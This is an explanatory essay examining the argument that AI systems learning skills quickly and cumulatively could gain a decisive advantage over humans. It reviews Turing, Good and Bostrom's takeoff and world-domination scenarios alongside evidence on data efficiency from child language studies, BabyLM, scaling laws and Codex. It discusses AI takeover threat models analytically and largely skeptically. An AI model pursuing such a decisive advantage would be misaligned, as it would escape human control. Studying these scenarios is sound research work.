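# How fast AI systems learn one skill after another, and whether that gives them a decisive advantage over humans

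## The argument and the measures it depends on

A child needs years to learn to talk, and an adult needs years more to become a programmer or an engineer. The main training run of a large language model, an artificial intelligence (AI) program that learns to read and write from a huge body of text, takes weeks or months, and whoever holds the finished model can copy it like any other file. Some writers on catastrophic AI risk conclude from this contrast that if a machine could master language, then programming, then engineering, each in days or months, and if every skill helped with the next, it might build up a lead that humanity could never close.

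That conclusion rests on several claims that can fail separately, and on the word "fast," which has at least four meanings.

### The premises

In full, the argument runs like this:

1. A general learner exists: one system, or one method, that can learn many unrelated domains without its builders redesigning it for each.
2. It learns each domain far faster than a person does.
3. Each domain it learns makes the next one quicker to learn (compounding, for short).
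4. What one copy has learned, every copy can have.
5. No person, institution or rival AI project catches up, or steps in, before the learner is far ahead.
6. So the learner, or whoever controls it, gains a decisive advantage.

Premises 1 to 4 are about the machine and do little to support premise 5, which is about everyone else. If a method lets one laboratory train an AI to program at an expert level in a month, it will do the same for any other laboratory that gets it.

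Copying matters because without it the result would be a single, extraordinarily learned worker. Compounding matters little if each skill takes only a week, because learning ten skills would then take ten weeks even without it, which is still very fast by human standards. It starts to matter when each skill takes months.

An AI system would also need more than fast learning to gain a decisive advantage over humans. A system that has learned everything in the textbooks knows more than any one person, but no more than people know collectively. To surpass people as a group, it would need something else, such as many copies working at once or original research.

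### Turing, Good and Bostrom

The early writers each supplied a part of this argument, and the parts do not fit together quite as neatly as later retellings suggest.

Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, a test in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. He guessed that a machine would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage to play the game well. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at that rate might finish the program in fifty years if they discarded nothing. To avoid this labor, he suggested writing a program for a child's mind, which he hoped would be simple, and then educating it.

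Turing's proposal includes premise 1, the general learner, but not premise 2. He assumed, as a first approximation, that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child. He knew that electronic parts ran roughly a thousand times faster than nerve cells, but he treated the difference as a margin of safety against losses of speed elsewhere and did not conclude that the machine could be taught faster. He wanted to save the programmers' time.

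Turing used an atomic pile as an analogy for something like compounding. A stray neutron entering the pile causes a disturbance that dies away if the pile is below critical size and grows if it is above. Turing suggested that most human minds are subcritical, meaning that an idea put into them produces on average less than one idea in reply, while a few produce whole theories. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical. He had no argument that it could, and he described the passage as one of his "recitations tending to produce belief."

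The statistician Good (1965) took the next step in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines. In a longer passage that Gizmodo reproduced, Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

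Good's feedback loop depends on one skill, machine design. Learning to drive or speak French contributes to the loop only if it makes the system a better designer. Under Premise 3, learning any domain helps with the next, and Good's reasoning supports this broader claim only for machine design. He also started from a machine that already outdoes everyone at everything, so he did not need to explain how quickly it had learned.

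The terms now used in the argument come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom used "takeoff" for the passage from a human baseline to strong superintelligence, a level vastly beyond the combined intellect of present-day humanity. The human baseline is roughly what a representative adult can do with the reference sources and tools of a developed country. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. These periods are much shorter than the words suggest in everyday use, so a transformation of the world over three years counts as moderate.

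Bostrom's model of the speed is a ratio:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how poorly the system responds to that effort. Past the point Bostrom called the crossover, most of the effort comes from the system itself. Suppose recalcitrance is a constant k and the system supplies all the effort, in proportion to its intelligence I. Then dI/dt = I/k, and intelligence grows exponentially.

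In Bostrom's more dramatic example, recalcitrance falls as 1/I. A constant outside effort c then gives dI/dt = cI, and he set c so that intelligence doubles every 18 months. Once the system adds its own effort, the equation becomes dI/dt = (c + I)I. Starting from the crossover, where I = c, the next doubling takes (1/c) × ln(4/3), or about 7.5 months, and a thousandfold increase takes just under 18 months. Bostrom offered these curves as illustrations, and the second depends heavily on the assumption that a smarter system is proportionally easier to improve. Compounding would be one reason for that assumption to hold, because a system that already knows mathematics should need less effort to learn physics.

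Katja Grace, an AI researcher who led an online reading group on the book, condensed the chapter into a ten-step argument in *Superintelligence 6* (2014) and said she did not think the argument worked. In her view, the most controversial step was the assumption that progress just above human level would either become explosive by itself or soon bring the system to the crossover.

Bostrom defined a project's decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination," where the project may include the people running it. This requires far more than being the best in the world at most things. He based his case that some project might reach this level on the size of leads in technology races. In six strategic races of the twentieth century, including those for the fission bomb and the first satellite, he estimated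 that the leader was between one and sixty months ahead of its nearest follower. A takeoff lasting days would be shorter than any of those leads, so only one project would be going through it at a time, whereas several projects could go through a takeoff lasting decades at once.

The moderate case is less obvious. Bostrom imagined a project that needs nine months to get from the human baseline to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, with a rival six months behind. The leader reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, before the rival reaches the crossover in month 15. Because growth is fastest at the end, the same six-month lead produces a much larger gap in capability than it did at the start.

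### The content overhang

One of Bostrom's reasons for expecting a quick takeoff was that a machine able to understand text could learn rapidly from centuries of existing writing, which he called a content overhang. He imagined a system that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at the speed of TextRunner, a research program of the time that extracted information from 500 million web pages. At first, such a system might be no better than a typical adult at solving problems overall, because it would think fast but know little. Within a few weeks, however, it would have mastered the contents of the Library of Congress and would know more than any human.

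His one condition was that the reader must remember what it reads, since getting through a library is of little use if the reader forgets the early books before reaching the later ones. He thought an AI system would probably have enough memory.

In the discussion beneath *Superintelligence 6*, Grace objected that the scenario has its events in an odd order. A system that reads at enormous speed would have read most of the internet before it reached human level, while it was still a poor reader, because that reading would have helped it improve. More generally, she argued that builders working toward human-level AI will use every source of improvement they can find, so it would be surprising to reach that level with a huge and easy one still unused.

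To resolve this problem, another participant suggested that systems below some threshold might be unable to read at all, then gain the ability suddenly. The same participant recognized that the overhang cannot explain this jump in reading ability, so the jump would need a separate explanation.

In 2014 this was a dispute about hypothetical machines. How language models acquire their abilities has since gone a long way toward settling it.

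### Training a language model

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a very large number of adjustable numerical settings. Before training, those settings are random and the output is gibberish. Developers then train the model in up to three ways.

Pretraining is the first stage of training and usually the largest. The developers break an enormous body of text into tokens, units somewhat shorter on average than an English word. Across trillions of tokens, the model predicts the next token, and the training program compares the prediction with the token that actually follows and shifts the model's settings slightly to make the right answer more probable. The model picks up whatever helps it predict, including grammar, geography and the rules of chess, without being taught these as separate subjects.

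Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of data that developers choose for a purpose. A few thousand questions with good answers can turn a model that only continues text into one that responds to requests.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The model attempts a task, something scores the attempt (such as a program that runs the model's code against tests, or a human rater), and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Turing had already described the main drawback, which is that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments applied. His example was a child who has to find the text of a poem by guessing, and who would take many blows if each wrong guess earned one. Pretraining provides a correction at every token, whereas a long attempt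 at a programming task may yield a single pass or fail. This is a good reason to do pretraining first, so that at least some of the model's early attempts succeed and can be rewarded.

A trained model can also learn from its current input, such as a few worked examples or a manual. Researchers call this in-context learning. It takes seconds and leaves no lasting change in the model.

Grace was largely right about public text. Language models learned to read by training on that text, so no developer ever had a model that could read like a ten-year-old but had not yet been trained on it. Bostrom was right that a machine could get through that much writing in weeks or months. But most of the gain from reading it came before anyone could plausibly call the system human-level, so it could not produce a sudden leap from that level.

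Some overhang does remain, because each model's pretraining data stops at some date and much useful material is in private archives or in forms other than text. A more capable model may also learn more from a page that a weaker model has already seen, much as a graduate student does when rereading an old textbook. It is hard to say how much this adds up to.

Grace made the same objection about hardware, where it has held up less well. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), an article in the philosophy journal *Think*, describes a "computing overhang," in which the software for general intelligence is developed late, when plenty of cheap computing power is already available, and spreads across it until the copies outnumber people. Developers have not left hardware idle in the way this scenario requires. Yet training a large model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so a developer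 who has just finished a training run owns or rents enough hardware to run a great many copies. That is all the hardware required for premise 4, that what one copy learns every copy can have.

James Fodor raised a different difficulty in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018). He argued that even if an AI could absorb a library in an afternoon, its reading speed would have no bearing on how long people take to work out how to build the next, more capable version, which is the interval that matters. A reader replied with a remark by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, that systems often go from terrible to excellent within days of training, but that this is almost irrelevant to the speed of takeoff. Christiano said takeoff speed depends on how much better the new system is than the one its builders could have trained six months before.

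### Four measures of speed

Fodor and Christiano both distinguished the time a system spends learning from the time people spend preparing it to learn. Claims about fast learning conflate at least four quantities.

Data is the amount of text, practice or experience a learner needs to reach a given level. A learner that needs little data has high sample efficiency. Computation is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, across all machines. Training time is how long the training run takes, excluding preparation. Development time is the calendar time from the decision to give a system a skill until the system has it, including research, data collection, failed runs and testing.

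A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A language model learns slowly when measured by data, because it reads vastly more words than a child ever hears, but its pretraining takes only a fraction of the length of a childhood. Spreading a run across ten times as many machines may cut the training time by nearly a factor of ten, while the computation stays the same or rises a little. This works only where the calculation can be split into parts that run at the same time, and Fodor doubted that every important algorithm could be. The plan Turing rejected, in which sixty programmers would write a mind by hand, is the extreme case, since it would have needed no data or training time but fifty years of development.

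Suppose a robot learns a new grip from twenty demonstrations in an hour, using a method that took a laboratory eight years to find. The robot would count as a fast learner only if the measure left out those eight years.

Premise 5, that nobody catches up or responds in time, depends on development time. Governments and rival laboratories respond in calendar time, and a three-week training run gives them no less warning if two years of visible preparation came before it. Computation also matters to this premise because it determines how many rivals can afford to follow. Data becomes the limiting factor wherever each new piece requires a physical experiment.

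The usual evidence for premise 2, that machines learn far faster than people, is about training time. Applying that figure to premise 5 requires a further argument that development will also be quick. One such argument is that development time may shrink too if AI systems take over the research, but this needs its own evidence.

An adult who learns programming in two years already has language, arithmetic and two decades of general experience. It is fair to compare those two years with a short fine-tuning run, because the model also starts from a broad base. Comparing the fine-tuning run with a whole human upbringing would unfairly count the person's earlier learning but not the model's.

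### An illustration of compounding

The difference between training time and development time also changes what compounding can achieve. The numbers here are invented to show the arithmetic.

Suppose a system has four skills to learn, each taking 90 days of training if learned alone. Without compounding, the total is 360 days. If each skill learned halves the training time for every later one, the four runs take 90, 45, 22.5 and 11.25 days. The total is then about 169 days, roughly 53% less.

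The next case adds 60 days of real-world testing for every skill, and this time does not shrink. Fodor gave a reason to expect something like this: experiments on mechanical, biological or social systems proceed at the speed of those systems, and he considered full computer simulation out of reach for most of them. If each skill must pass its test before work on the next begins, four tests add 240 days to both totals.

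| Schedule | No compounding | Each skill halves the next one's training | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | 360 days | about 169 days | about 53% |
| Each test finishes before the next skill starts | 600 days | about 409 days | about 32% |
| Tests run alongside later training and each other | 420 days | about 229 days | about 46% |

Compounding saves 191 days in every row, but the total number of days varies. The last row shows that the total depends a good deal on whether testing delays the next skill, which it will if that skill builds on the test results.

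Longer sequences make the contrast sharper. If training time halves with each skill, the total stays below 180 days however many skills follow. Training a hundred skills would take barely longer than training eight, so training alone would look like an explosion. With 60 days of sequential testing for each skill, ten skills take about 780 days, compared with 1,500 without compounding. As the sequence lengthens, the average time per skill falls from 150 days toward 60, so the overall speed-up approaches 2.5 times but never exceeds it. Raising that limit would require faster testing, even with perfect transfer from one skill to the next.

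Halving is also a generous assumption. If each skill cut the training time of the next by only 10%, the four runs would total about 310 days, a saving of 14%, or 8% once sequential testing is included.

The plausible rate of learning depends on how much an earlier skill reduces the work of learning the next. Grace made a rough calculation of this kind for Google. Suppose the company makes its search engine 10% faster to use. Its own employees use search, so the improvement also speeds up their work. But if they search for only a couple of minutes a day, about 0.5% of their working hours, they save 0.05% of their time, and the next round of improvements arrives 1.0005 times as fast. She reckoned that for a 10% improvement in Google's services to make its staff close to 10% more productive, the company would also have to drive their cars, arrange their meals and organize their thoughts.

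## Language: a child's first years and a model's pretraining

Children and language models both start without language, and researchers have estimated how many words each takes in while learning it. This makes language a good first case for testing premise 2, the claim that machines learn a domain far faster than people do.

### How much a child hears

Most children say their first words at around twelve months and begin to combine two words between about eighteen months and two years. By three they usually speak in short sentences, and by five they have most of the grammar of their language, although their vocabulary keeps growing for decades. These ages vary a good deal between children.

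In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), the Stanford psychologist Michael Frank estimated that a child hears at most roughly a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five. Children in homes with little talk may hear only a tenth of that, and they still become able to learn the rules of a new board game at school. Frank's upper estimate for a twenty-year-old who reads two or three books a week is about 400 million words, heard and read.

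### How much a model reads

Meta released the largest of its Llama 3.1 models in 2024 and reported pretraining it on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11.5 trillion words. A year later Alibaba reported about 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, wrote in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that leading models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

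Patel assumed that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour. Over 16 waking hours, that makes 32,000 words a day, or about 11.7 million a year. At that rate, a child would need about a million years to hear as many words as Llama 3.1 was trained on.

| Learner, with Frank's estimate of words | Words | Llama 3.1's words as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little talk | 6 million | about 1.9 million |
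| Five-year-old who hears a lot of talk | 60 million | about 190,000 |
| Twenty-year-old who reads heavily | 400 million | about 29,000 |

In 2023, Frank estimated that the gap was a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. Developers have since trained models on much more text, so the gap has widened.

The model took less time than the child, however. Meta reported that training used about 31 million processor-hours, on up to 16,000 graphics processors at once. If all of them had run throughout, training would have lasted about 80 days, compared with five years for the child. A single processor would have needed about 3,500 years. Together, the processors handled about 1.7 million words a second, so they would have processed a five-year-old's 60 million words in a little over half a minute.

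On this evidence premise 2 is true of training time and badly false of data. The 80 days also leave out development time.

The comparison is unfair to Llama 3.1 in one respect, because the model learned much more than a five-year-old's English. Some of those 15 trillion tokens went into learning to write in several languages and answer questions about law and chemistry. Frank raised a similar problem about testing, since researchers give language models hard reasoning problems and give children simple tasks with plenty of help. But he expected a gap to remain after fairer tests, because human adults pass most of the tests given to language models after encountering far less language.

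### Models trained on a child's share

A more direct comparison limits a model to roughly the number of words a child hears. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition held yearly since 2023, has one track limited to 100 million words of training text and another limited to 10 million.

In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (2025), Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues reported on 32 models. The best results generally came from changes to the model's design or to the task it trained on. Many entrants tried curriculum learning, training the model on simple text before difficult text as one would teach a pupil, but this was less effective. In the 100-million-word track, no new entry had a higher average score than the best baseline, a version of the previous year's winning design.

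These small models do best at grammar. A common test gives the model two sentences that differ in one grammatical detail and checks whether it assigns the correct one a higher probability. On one such test, some entries scored about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable settings) that had trained on far more text. On a set of language-understanding tasks, the entries scored below both the large model and people.

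They also lacked in-context learning, which accounts for much of large models' usefulness. The organizers had wanted to use it in some of the tests, but it did not emerge reliably from so little data. They cited earlier work in which the internal mechanism for it appeared only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A five-year-old has heard perhaps a fiftieth of that and can already follow the rules of an unfamiliar game.

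Even these results may overstate the models' ability. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) pointed out that most of the models they reviewed went through their text three to ten times, whereas a child hears a given sentence once. The first two rounds of BabyLM put no limit on repetition, so a model could stay within the 100-million-word limit and still process a billion words by going through its text ten times. The grammar test is also easier than what people do, because it pairs each incorrect sentence with a correct version, and a person can judge a sentence on its own.

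Bazin and colleagues also found that training on text resembling what children hear had mixed effects on performance. Only about 10% of the second challenge winner's training mixture was speech directed at children, and the winner of the third challenge's 10-million-word track used none. So teams win BabyLM tracks partly by choosing better text than children get.

*Qwenfant* (2026) goes further in that direction. It describes a model that improved on its own baseline by training on text that a large language model had summarized and translated. The model was entered in a new track covering English, Dutch and Chinese, which Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*. The small model stays within its word limit, but the large one had to be trained on an enormous amount of text to write good summaries. The result is better evidence about the quality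 of training text than about learning language from a child's experience.

In *Baby Scale*, Stanford researchers Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained small models on transcripts of speech in the homes of 20 English-speaking families whose children, aged 6 to 36 months, had worn cameras. Models trained on a single family's transcripts, about 142,000 tokens on average, scored around 55% on a grammar test where guessing gives 50%. With all 20 families combined, about 2.8 million tokens, one of the models reached 67%. Its score for basic knowledge of the world stayed at 50%, no better than guessing.

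Some of that failure probably comes from what the transcripts leave out. When a parent says "put it back in there", the child can see the block and the box and learns something about them, but the transcript contains almost nothing about either. Feng and colleagues suggested that talk at home may also be too narrow a source for learning about the wider world. When they trained models on up to 200 million words of dialogue that GPT-4 generated to cover varied situations, the models' world knowledge did improve.

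In a follow-up, *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, Feng and Frank (2026) trained each model on 100,000 words from the home of one of 16 children. Every child's models predicted new speech from that child's home better than speech from other homes. About 95% of this advantage came from words that the model had not seen in training, such as names and household terms, though these made up only about 6% of the test. A simple program that counts sequences of up to five words also showed much of the pattern, so there is little sign that the models had learned a different grammar from each home.

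With the total number of words fixed, adding speech from more homes helped the models predict a pooled sample from all the homes, but it had no clear effect on grammar at that size. Children get from one household's talk to a language they can use with strangers, whereas the models in this experiment mostly learned what their household talks about. However, the models had far less to learn from, since Feng and Frank's whole collection came to 4.67 million words and a child may hear tens of millions in the first few years.

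### Whether learning speeds up

The total number of words is a poor guide to how learning proceeds. If what a child already knows makes the next word easier to learn, the child has something like compounding within a single skill. In the August 2026 preprint *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank tested whether this happens in children and in small language models.

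He started with an accumulator model, which treats each word as a bucket. Each time the child hears the word, a drop falls into the bucket, and when the bucket is full the child can say the word. The drops are all the same size in a pure accumulator, but in an accelerating accumulator they get bigger over time, so an older child needs to hear a new word fewer times.

Frank fitted this idea to five sets of records covering 1,841 children between 8 and 36 months old, three from American English and one each from Norwegian and Japanese. Parents had filled in a standard vocabulary checklist at least three times for each child. The main equation is:

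log-odds that a child says a word = ξ + κ × ln(t / 18) + ln(H) − δ

t is the child's age in months, and 18 months is a reference age. ξ (xi) measures how efficiently the child learns, δ (delta) is the difficulty of the word, and H is a constant for waking hours in a month. The important term is κ (kappa), which gives the acceleration. If κ is 1, the odds of saying a word grow in proportion to age. Frank found no significant change in how much speech children hear as they get older, so age also serves as a proxy for the number of words heard.

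Across the five sets of records, average κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, far above 1. Suppose a child has a 10% chance of saying a particular word at 18 months. Six months later, the chance would be about 13% if κ were 1, but about 75% if κ were 11.5, the value for one of the English datasets.

The pure accumulator also described real children very poorly. It fit the checklists only if children learned common early words at ages ranging from 5 months to 254 months, which is past age 21. In the accelerating version, the range for the same words was 14 to 35 months.

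For comparison, Frank trained GPT-2, a small and fairly old language model design, on up to 24 million words of recorded conversation with children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. He measured how quickly each word became predictable, both during a single training run and across 180 separate models trained on increasing amounts of text. κ was around 1 in both cases. The children's values were still far higher when he analyzed their records with the method he had used on GPT-2.

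Overall, each doubling of the text removed about a fifth of the models' prediction error that could still be removed, and this fraction stayed the same from half a million words to 24 million. Since each doubling takes twice as many words as the last, each additional word helped the models less than the one before, whereas the children's returns increased as they learned.

This is evidence against compounding within language for small models at this scale. It is weaker evidence for compounding in children, because Frank's equation measures the acceleration without identifying its cause. A toddler's memory and processing speed improve over the same months, which could speed up word learning regardless of which words the child already knows. The other possible cause is what Frank called "learning to learn," in which children use the words and grammar they already know, and their understanding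 of other people, to work out what a new word means.

Known words alone seem unlikely to explain why children's vocabulary growth accelerates. Frank's supplement describes an earlier model by Mitchell and McMurray in which each learned word makes later ones easier to learn. They found that this effect changes the timing and shape of vocabulary growth but cannot make growth accelerate unless the spread of word difficulties already does so. Knowledge of grammar or of speakers' intentions could still contribute.

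The study has other limits. It relied on parents' reports of which words their children said, and a child may understand a word for months before being able to pronounce it, so some of the acceleration could reflect better pronunciation. The study did not manipulate what the children heard, so its evidence is limited to statistical fit. GPT-2 trained on 24 million words is also far below the scale at which in-context learning appears, so a larger model might behave differently. Finally, word learning can neither support nor refute Premise 3, which concerns whether learning one domain helps with another.

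### Explanations for the gap

In 2023 Frank offered three explanations for why children need so little language, and said more than one could be true. Evolution may have given children a head start, they may connect words to things they sense, and other people may teach them through conversation. In 2026 he raised a fourth possibility, learning to learn.

Some developmental psychologists think infants are born with basic knowledge of objects, people and events. Others think inherited constraints on the brain steer children quickly toward such knowledge. A popular version of this idea compares evolution to pretraining, and a newborn to a model that has already been trained for billions of years.

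Patel argued that the genome is too small for parents to pass on a trained network the size of a leading AI model. He put the genome at three gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while a leading model's parameters take up terabytes. The genome's three billion letters need only two bits each, so the total is actually under one gigabyte, which strengthens his point.

Genes could still pass on a good way of learning, however, and Patel himself suggested that evolution found the right settings and training goals for the brain. The code that defines a language model and its training procedure is also tiny compared with the finished parameters, but changing a few lines can ruin the result. The genome is too small to hold as much knowledge as a trained model, but it could hold structure that makes learning much quicker.

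Patel also objected that evolution cannot explain why an educated person keeps learning new skills from so little practice. This counts against the idea that evolution gave people only a head start, since that benefit should fade as models catch up, but an inherited learning method would keep helping throughout life.

A child hears "dog" while looking at one, whereas a model trained on text has to infer what dogs are like from other words. Counting sight and sound as data also raises the human total sharply. Patel put it at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which would close much of the gap. Still, 15 trillion tokens is 150 to 1,500 times as much as 10 to 100 billion.

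Patel doubted that this extra input explains much, because blind people and deaf people receive far less of it and are just as intelligent. This is good evidence that no single sense is essential, but weak evidence about the senses in general, since a blind child can still hear and handle a dog, and a deaf child can see one. He also claimed that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words' worth of language. But signed languages are full languages, and a child of signing parents may see them all day, so his claim needs a count of signs, which he did not give.

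BabyLM has tested on a small scale whether sensory input helps a model learn language, and so far the results have not shown that it does. The third challenge had a track for models that train on images as well as text, and its only entry scored below the organizers' baselines. Charpentier and colleagues suspected that the track itself was part of the problem, because entrants had to use image data that another model had already processed. Captioned pictures also don't let a model move around or handle objects.

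In conversation, adults answer children, correct them and talk about whatever the child is looking at. Frank noted that developers add something comparable late in a model's training, when they use human ratings to guide reinforcement learning. He thought this probably explained the success of chatbots such as ChatGPT.

The third BabyLM Challenge tested interaction earlier, in a track where a larger model could comment on or correct a small model's writing. The winning entry had the small model finish stories and rewarded it according to the larger model's ratings. It did slightly better than the organizers' interactive baseline, but interaction was generally less effective than ordinary pretraining on text. Simplified speech is a doubtful explanation too. Frank cited research finding that parents do not usually adjust their language closely to a child's stage. Sorting text from simple to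 difficult has also not reliably helped models.

**Learning to learn** is the explanation that most directly fits Frank's acceleration result, and its nearest equivalent in a model may be in-context learning. A large model can use a new word correctly after seeing it in one sentence, much as a preschooler might say "ibex" the day after a trip to the zoo. But the model acquires this ability only after reading more language than any child ever hears. Learning to learn could explain a child's later efficiency, but something else has to explain how the child becomes that efficient after hearing so few words.

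None of these explanations has strong experimental support yet, and the ones involving the senses and conversation are hard to test with text alone.

### Whether larger models would close the gap

Larger models learn more from each token, but Patel argued that size alone could not close the gap between models and children. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections, and he put the largest current models at roughly 5 trillion parameters. He argued that even unlimited growth would reduce the data needed only about tenfold. He did not show the calculation, which is short.

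It uses a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2022 with their model Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A and B are constants. The second term is the loss from having too small a model, and the third is the loss from having too little data.

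Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of computation, which is proportional to N × D, and divides it in the best way between size and data. At that point, a slightly larger model trained on slightly less data would do no better. Raising N by 1% reduces the size term by about 0.34%, while lowering D by 1% increases the data term by about 0.28%. These changes cancel when

0.34 × (A/N^0.34) = 0.28 × (B/D^0.28)

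so the size term is 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, times the data term. Together they are 1.82 times the data term.

With unlimited parameters, the size term disappears, so the data term can grow to 1.82 times its old value without making the model worse. Because that term varies as 1/D^0.28, the amount of data can fall by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5.

A model twenty times as large, enough to match Patel's count of connections in the brain, would need about 4.5 times less data. Even cutting Llama 3.1's training data by the full factor of 8.5 would leave about 1.35 trillion words, more than 20,000 times what a child in a talkative home hears by age five.

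Patel said that different constants would not change the nature of the result, which is right for nearby exponents. Replacing 0.28 with 0.32, the exponent that Frank's small models gave on conversations with children, changes the factor only to about 8. The starting point matters more. Developers often train a small model on far more text than the best division would suggest, because a small model is cheaper to run. If such a model's size term were three times its data term, unlimited parameters would reduce the text needed by a factor of about 140, which is still far from enough.

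The formula also assumes that the two kinds of loss add up, and that a curve fitted to models of limited size still holds as size goes to infinity. It doesn't account for repeated passes through the same text. It predicts loss, which is only loosely related to whether a model can hold a conversation or learn a new game.

Its most important assumption is that the method stays the same. The exponents describe one family of models, trained in one way on one broad kind of text, and a better method would follow a different curve. Patel concluded that people are already on a different curve. The BabyLM results also suggest, on a small scale, that the method matters, since the gains came mostly from new designs and training tasks. Finding a method as efficient as a child's is a research problem, so the time it takes counts as development time, and a scaling curve can't predict how long that will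 be.

Developers have not had to solve that problem for language, because people had already written trillions of words and a developer can spread the cost of training over every copy of the finished model. In a field without so many existing examples, a learner that needs this much data would have to generate its own practice or wait for someone to collect the data.

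## Programming: a second skill learned on top of language

Programming is the clearest real case of an AI system learning one skill and then another. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 further on computer code. Researchers have measured how much learning language first helps with programming, so this case bears directly on premise 3, the claim that each domain makes the next one quicker to learn.

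### How long people take

After a first programming course of a few months, many students still cannot write a working program. In 2001 a group led by the computer scientist Michael McCracken gave a set of basic problems to 216 students at four universities who had taken their first courses, and the average score was about 23 out of 110. In a 1996 review of the psychology of programming, Leon Winslow estimated that a novice takes roughly ten years to become an expert.

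Professional competence comes somewhere in between. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, hires skilled people to attempt the same tasks it gives those systems. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they average about five years of relevant experience.

People also learn faster when they can build on an earlier skill. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) recalled writing his first line of the programming language Zig in April 2021. He already knew how to program, so he only had to learn a new language, and within a year he had used it to build the first version of Bun, a large program for running and packaging JavaScript.

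### From GPT-3 to Codex

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it could write a few simple programs, though OpenAI had not set out to teach it programming. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub, the site where programmers share code, already held solutions to many existing ones. Each problem describes a short Python function, and an average of 7.7 automatic tests check the answer. With one attempt per problem, the GPT-3 models solved almost none.

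Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 models on 159 gigabytes of Python from GitHub, for a total of 100 billion tokens. The largest of the resulting Codex models, with 12 billion parameters, solved 28.8% of the problems in one attempt and more than 70% given 100 attempts at each. Further training on about 50,000 self-contained problems raised the one-attempt score to 37.7%.

Training the 12-billion-parameter GPT-3 took hundreds of petaflop/s-days, and turning it into Codex took a similar amount. One petaflop/s-day is the computation a machine does in a day at a thousand trillion operations per second. A cluster running at 20 times that speed would complete 200 petaflop/s-days in ten days, so training probably took days or weeks. OpenAI collected the code in May 2020 and published the paper in July 2021. Those 14 months are a better guide to development time, although they include writing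 the paper and exclude any work before the data collection.

Codex needed far more practice than a person. Its training data contained hundreds of millions of lines of code, while a developer who read 1,000 new lines every working day for 40 years would read about 10 million. Chen and colleagues still expected that a strong student who had finished an introductory course would solve more of the problems than Codex did.

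Codex also had trouble writing programs that chained simple operations, such as converting text to lower case and then removing every third character. Each step the researchers added cut its success rate by a factor of about two to three, whereas a person who can program two such steps can generally program ten.

Later models quickly got better at writing short functions. WizardCoder, a 2023 model about the same size as Codex, scored 57.3% on HumanEval. DeepSeek-Coder trained on 2 trillion tokens from 87 programming languages, 20 times as many as Codex. Coding agents, which can edit a whole project and run its tests with little supervision, became common only in the first half of 2025.

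AI systems went from GPT-3's near-zero score to agents that could do substantial professional work in about five or six years, close to the time a person needs to become a competent programmer. The training runs took up only a small part of that time. A new laboratory could make the same progress faster because it would not have to repeat all the research.

### How much knowing English helps with Python

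In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, published five months before the Codex paper, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) measured how much a model's earlier training on text helped it learn Python. They trained models of many sizes on Python alone, and others on ordinary text before fine-tuning them on Python. They then compared how well each model predicted Python code it had not seen.

Their measure was effective data transferred. Suppose a model that has read English reaches a certain loss (prediction error) after a small amount of Python. A second model of the same size, starting with random settings, needs more Python to reach the same loss. The additional amount it needs is the effective data transferred. Where Python was scarce, a simple formula fitted the results well:

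D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_T is the effective data transferred and D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, both in characters. N is the number of parameters, excluding those that only encode tokens and their positions. For transfer from text to Python, the fitted values were k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

Take a small model of 40 million parameters, fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, which is roughly the length of a short book:

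D_T = 19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38
≈ 19,000 × 9.68 × 774
≈ 142 million characters

So training on English replaced about 142 million additional characters of Python, about 475 times the amount of Python this model was trained on. For the same case, Hernandez and colleagues estimated a multiple of about 1,000 from their graph. The formula is fitted to many training runs, and its estimate for any one run can be off by a factor of two.

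The relative benefit shrinks as the model trains on more Python. With ten times as much Python, the formula gives 215 million characters transferred, only 72 times the amount of Python supplied. Making the model ten times as large multiplies the amount transferred by about 2.4, roughly the same gain as supplying 100 times as much Python.

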